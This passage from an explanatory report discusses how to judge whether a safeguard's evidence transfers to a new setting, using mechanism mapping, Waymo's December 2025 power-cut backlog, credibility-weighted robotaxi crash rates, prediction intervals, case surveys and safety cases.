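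These questions are good for finding weak spots, but they don't give a threshold for going ahead, so two careful people could agree on every answer and still reach different decisions.

### Mapping a safeguard

*External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (Williams, 2017) sets out a more detailed method called *mechanism mapping*. The planner writes down each step by which a measure is supposed to produce its result, then what each step assumes about the setting, and then what the new setting is actually like. A mismatch between the assumptions and the new setting shows where the measure is likely to fail.

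Williams applies it to a nutrition programme. In rural Tamil Nadu, in southern India, the programme gave extra food and advice to pregnant and nursing mothers, and child malnutrition fell. The same design in rural Bangladesh improved mothers' knowledge but not nutrition. It failed at the step where a mother gives the extra food to herself and her child, because men usually did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what. All the earlier steps had worked, so the programme needed to change only whom it advised.

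An average over many studies can hide such a mismatch. In 2015 Zimbabwe adopted an HIV treatment that had done well in a range of trials, and many patients soon stopped taking it. One of the drugs causes hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a genetic variant that is rare worldwide but common in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwean scientists had already identified the problem.

The same method works for an AI safeguard. Waymo's robotaxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but a car can request a remote check before crossing if it is uncertain. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that this worked well in small power cuts. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests at once caused a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

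| Step | What the step assumes | Small power cuts | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops at a dark signal | It recognises that the signal is off | True | Mostly true |
| If unsure, it asks for a check | It has a working connection | True | Apparently true |
| It gets a quick reply | Requests are few enough to handle | True | False |
| It drives on | The road ahead is clear | True | Sometimes false |

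The support factor that ran out was spare capacity to answer requests. An example with invented numbers shows why small power cuts gave little warning. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, they keep up easily. At 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes for an answer. A safeguard like this can go from working well to failing badly when demand only doubles.

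The last row has a separate cause. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at the university, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. More staff would not necessarily have solved this, because staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear a jam in which one car has to move before the next can.

Waymo had set up the checks when its service was much smaller, so its growth had used up some of the spare capacity, much as California's reform used up the supply of good teachers. The company responded by giving cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. Williams warns that such changes make a measure fit its setting better but make the earlier evidence less relevant.

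A map gives only the direction of an effect, and may not give even that if one difference helps and another hurts. It is also much easier to draw after a failure. Someone planning for power cuts in 2024 might have left out the third row. Cartwright and Hardie recommend a "pre-mortem", in which planners imagine that the measure has failed and try to explain why. Asking local people can also help. In Bangladesh, fieldworkers and mothers told evaluators that the nutritional advice should have reached more of the family.

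### Weighing a site's record against the fleet's

If a system has already run at several sites, statisticians can estimate how much the sites differ without knowing why. They can then decide how far to trust a new site's own record. *Partial pooling* means estimating one site's rate from its own record and the record of other sites, weighted by how much each tells. Insurers call this credibility theory. The weight on the site's own record is

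*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is the site's exposure and *k* is the exposure at which its own record and everybody else's count equally. The estimate is

*Z* × site's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × rate for all sites.

In an invented example, robotaxis have driven 1 million miles in a new city without a crash. The fleet as a whole has 1.3 crashes per million miles, and *k* is 4 million miles. The weight *Z* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, so the estimate for the new city is

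0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 crashes per million miles.

The clean record lowers the estimate by only a fifth, which is reasonable because a city as dangerous as the rest of the fleet would have no crashes in its first million miles 27 per cent of the time. With three crashes instead of none, the estimate would be 1.64. After 16 million miles without a crash, *Z* would be 0.8 and the estimate would drop to 0.26.

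The value of *k* depends on how much the sites' true rates differ. If crashes are independent and each city has a steady rate, *k* is the average rate divided by the variance of the cities' true rates. A *k* of 4 million miles then means a variance of 1.3 / 4, or 0.325, so a typical city's true rate is about 0.57 above or below the average. If cities hardly differed, *k* would be huge and an insurer could charge the same price everywhere. The more they differ, the smaller *k* is and the sooner each city's own record outweighs the average.

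### Pricing robotaxis in a new city

In the paper on robotaxi liability, Jang applies this method to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. The count includes crashes of every severity, whoever was at fault, so the rates are much higher than those for injury crashes or insurance claims. Jang estimated the mileage from Waymo's published totals.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Pooled estimate |
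|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |
| All four | 116.0 | 5.59 | | |

The estimate for Austin moves most of the way to the average, as expected for a city with so few miles. The pooled estimate for Phoenix, 4.37, is more surprising because the city's 134 crashes put its rate between about 2.4 and 3.4 if chance is the only source of error.

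These weights imply a *k* of about 56 million miles. Jang derived this figure from how much the crash rate varied within each city between software versions and quarters. If each city's crashes had occurred independently and at a steady rate, the same city totals would give a *k* of about 0.7 million miles, and Austin's own record would get a weight of about 0.9. An insurer has some reason to prefer the higher, more cautious figure, because next year's software could change the crash rate. But public data do not include mileage for each version, so part of the variation may come from rough mileage estimates.

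Jang also tested how well each model predicted crashes in a city left out of its data. The model with a single rate for all cities did very badly. The other three cities' combined rate would have predicted about 345 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134. Models that allowed rates to differ between cities did far better, mainly because their predictions had wider uncertainty ranges.

For cities with no record, Jang used maps, census data and fatal crash records to measure how closely they resembled the four cities with a record. Boston was most like San Francisco, and Denver was most like Austin and Phoenix. The median forecasts were 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, 0.98 for Denver and 0.68 for Miami. The 95 per cent range for Miami was 0.05 to 11.3.

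These medians look much too low beside the 5.59 in the existing cities. The paper's formula for new cities seems to leave out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in nearly all the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise the medians to roughly 7, 6 and 4. An insurer who relied on the published forecasts might charge far too little.

How the forecasts respond to new data is more useful. If Miami had no crashes in its first million miles, its median would fall from 0.68 to 0.30, and if it had three, its median would rise to 2.13. Denver's forecast is more certain at the start, so its median would move less, to 0.65 with no crashes or 1.76 with three. An insurer should therefore change its price faster in cities it initially knows less about.

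With only four cities, the similarity measure predicted no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that detecting an advantage would take about twelve cities. That many may soon be available, since The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts Waymo's expansion at 15 American cities. The same article reports that the cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for.

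Jang warns that the measure may miss hazards peculiar to driverless cars and mentions construction zones. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, and the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo had driven in California for years, so a new type of road in a familiar state can evidently be as much of a new setting as a new city.

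### The average site and the next site

As with the sepsis model, the range around an average effect does not predict the result at any one hospital. A hospital about to install a safeguard needs to know the range of effects it might get itself, which can be much wider.

Suppose researchers have measured a safeguard's effect at many sites. At each site they calculate a rate ratio, the harm rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. They take the logarithm of each ratio so that halving and doubling the rate are equally far from no change. The mean log ratio is −1.0, with a standard error of 0.1, and the true log ratios vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.5.

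The 95 per cent range for the average is −1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.1. Converted back from logarithms, this is a ratio of 0.30 to 0.45, so on average the safeguard prevents more than half of the harm. For a new site, the variation between sites has to be added:

−1.0 ± 1.96 × √(0.1² + 0.5²).

This gives a ratio between about 0.14 and 1.0, so the harm rate at the next site could fall by anywhere from zero to about 86%. It would fall by less than half at about one new site in four.

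More sites would hardly narrow this second range. Even if researchers knew the average perfectly, a new site's ratio could still be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.98, because the sites themselves differ. Narrowing the range further requires finding out why they differ, which means returning to the search for support factors.

In *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) show how often the distinction matters in medicine. They examined 479 meta-analyses that found a statistically significant average effect and some variation between studies. In 72 per cent, the range of effects expected in a new setting included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20 per cent, the range included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. For example, seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps showed a clear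 average benefit, but the chance of no benefit or harm in a new setting was about 15 per cent.

The range also has to be wider with so few trials, because they give a poor estimate of the variation between sites. IntHout and colleagues replace 1.96 with 2.45 for seven studies. In the invented example, having only seven sites would also make the average less certain, and the range for a new site would run from about 0.10 to 1.4, which includes a substantial increase in harm.

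The method assumes that the next site resembles the earlier ones about as much as they resemble each other. If the earlier sites were all teaching hospitals that had volunteered, the range may not cover a small rural clinic. No calculation can settle whether the clinic belongs in the group, so someone still has to compare the sites as Cartwright and Williams recommend.

### Turning case studies into data

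Many deployments have written accounts but no comparable figures. A *case survey* turns such accounts into data. Robert Yin and Karen Heald described the method in 1975 as a way to combine policy researchers' many case studies. Researchers collect all the case studies they can find on a subject and write a list of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. For AI deployments, they might ask whether a person reviewed each output, whether staff had training and whether anyone was hurt. At least two people then answer the questions separately for every case, and the researchers check how often they agree.

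The results can show which conditions tend to accompany success. If safeguards nearly always failed at sites without spare staff, spare staff would be a good candidate for a support factor. Jiao and colleagues did something similar with 1,331 incidents involving children, though most of their material was news coverage rather than full case studies.

The main objection is that a case survey can only include what somebody chose to write up, which can be badly misleading. In an invented example, 100 hospitals install an AI tool and 50 of them appoint a safety lead. The lead makes no difference, and 30 deployments succeed in each group. All the successful hospitals publish an account. Hospitals with a safety lead also publish all 20 of their failures, because the lead insists on it, while the others publish only 5 of their 20.

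| | Published successes | Published failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety lead | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Without a safety lead | 30 | 5 | 86% |

Someone who surveyed the published accounts would conclude that safety leads are harmful. If hospitals with and without a lead had published the same fraction of their failures, the lead would have appeared to make no difference, although both success rates would still have looked too high. As with published safety records, adding more cases would not correct the error without a list of every hospital that installed the tool.

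Coders also have to distinguish sites that had no training from sites whose accounts do not mention it. A short company announcement may omit conditions that a long academic study would describe, and a careless coder would record them as absent.

### Safety cases

Someone approving a deployment may have to combine a fleet total, a forecast for the next site and a few local reports into one decision. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The writer divides one overall claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

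A hypothetical robotaxi company might claim that in its first year in a new city, its cars will injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Its safety case could look like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The cars injure fewer people elsewhere | Injury rates compared with human drivers | Whole fleet |
| The advantage is likely to hold in a new city | Range of results expected at the next site | Several cities |
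| The city has the necessary support factors | Mechanism map and a simulated power cut | New city |
| The company will notice problems early and stop | Monitoring plan with limits set in advance | New city and fleet |

This format makes it harder to use evidence to support a claim it has no bearing on. Another 100 million miles in Phoenix would strengthen the first claim but not the third. A successful drill in the new city would support the third, though it would not help estimate an injury rate. The format also shows how doubts add up. If the four claims are independent and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81 per cent.

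In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that safety depends on the whole arrangement in which people use a model, including its tools, its memory and the staff who oversee it. They want safety cases to include measurements over time under realistic conditions. These would help identify systems that are safe on the first day but become less safe as their memory fills up or their users stop checking.

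The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

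A regulator can reduce this bias by paying a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, and by making the company say in advance which results would refute each claim. The robotaxi company might promise to stop if it had five or more crashes in its first million miles. At the fleet's rate of 1.3 per million, it would have to stop only about 1 time in 100. But in a city where the cars crashed twice as often, they would still pass 88 per cent of the time. The separate team should point this out and ask for further limits at 5 million and 10 million miles, when a doubling would be much easier to detect.
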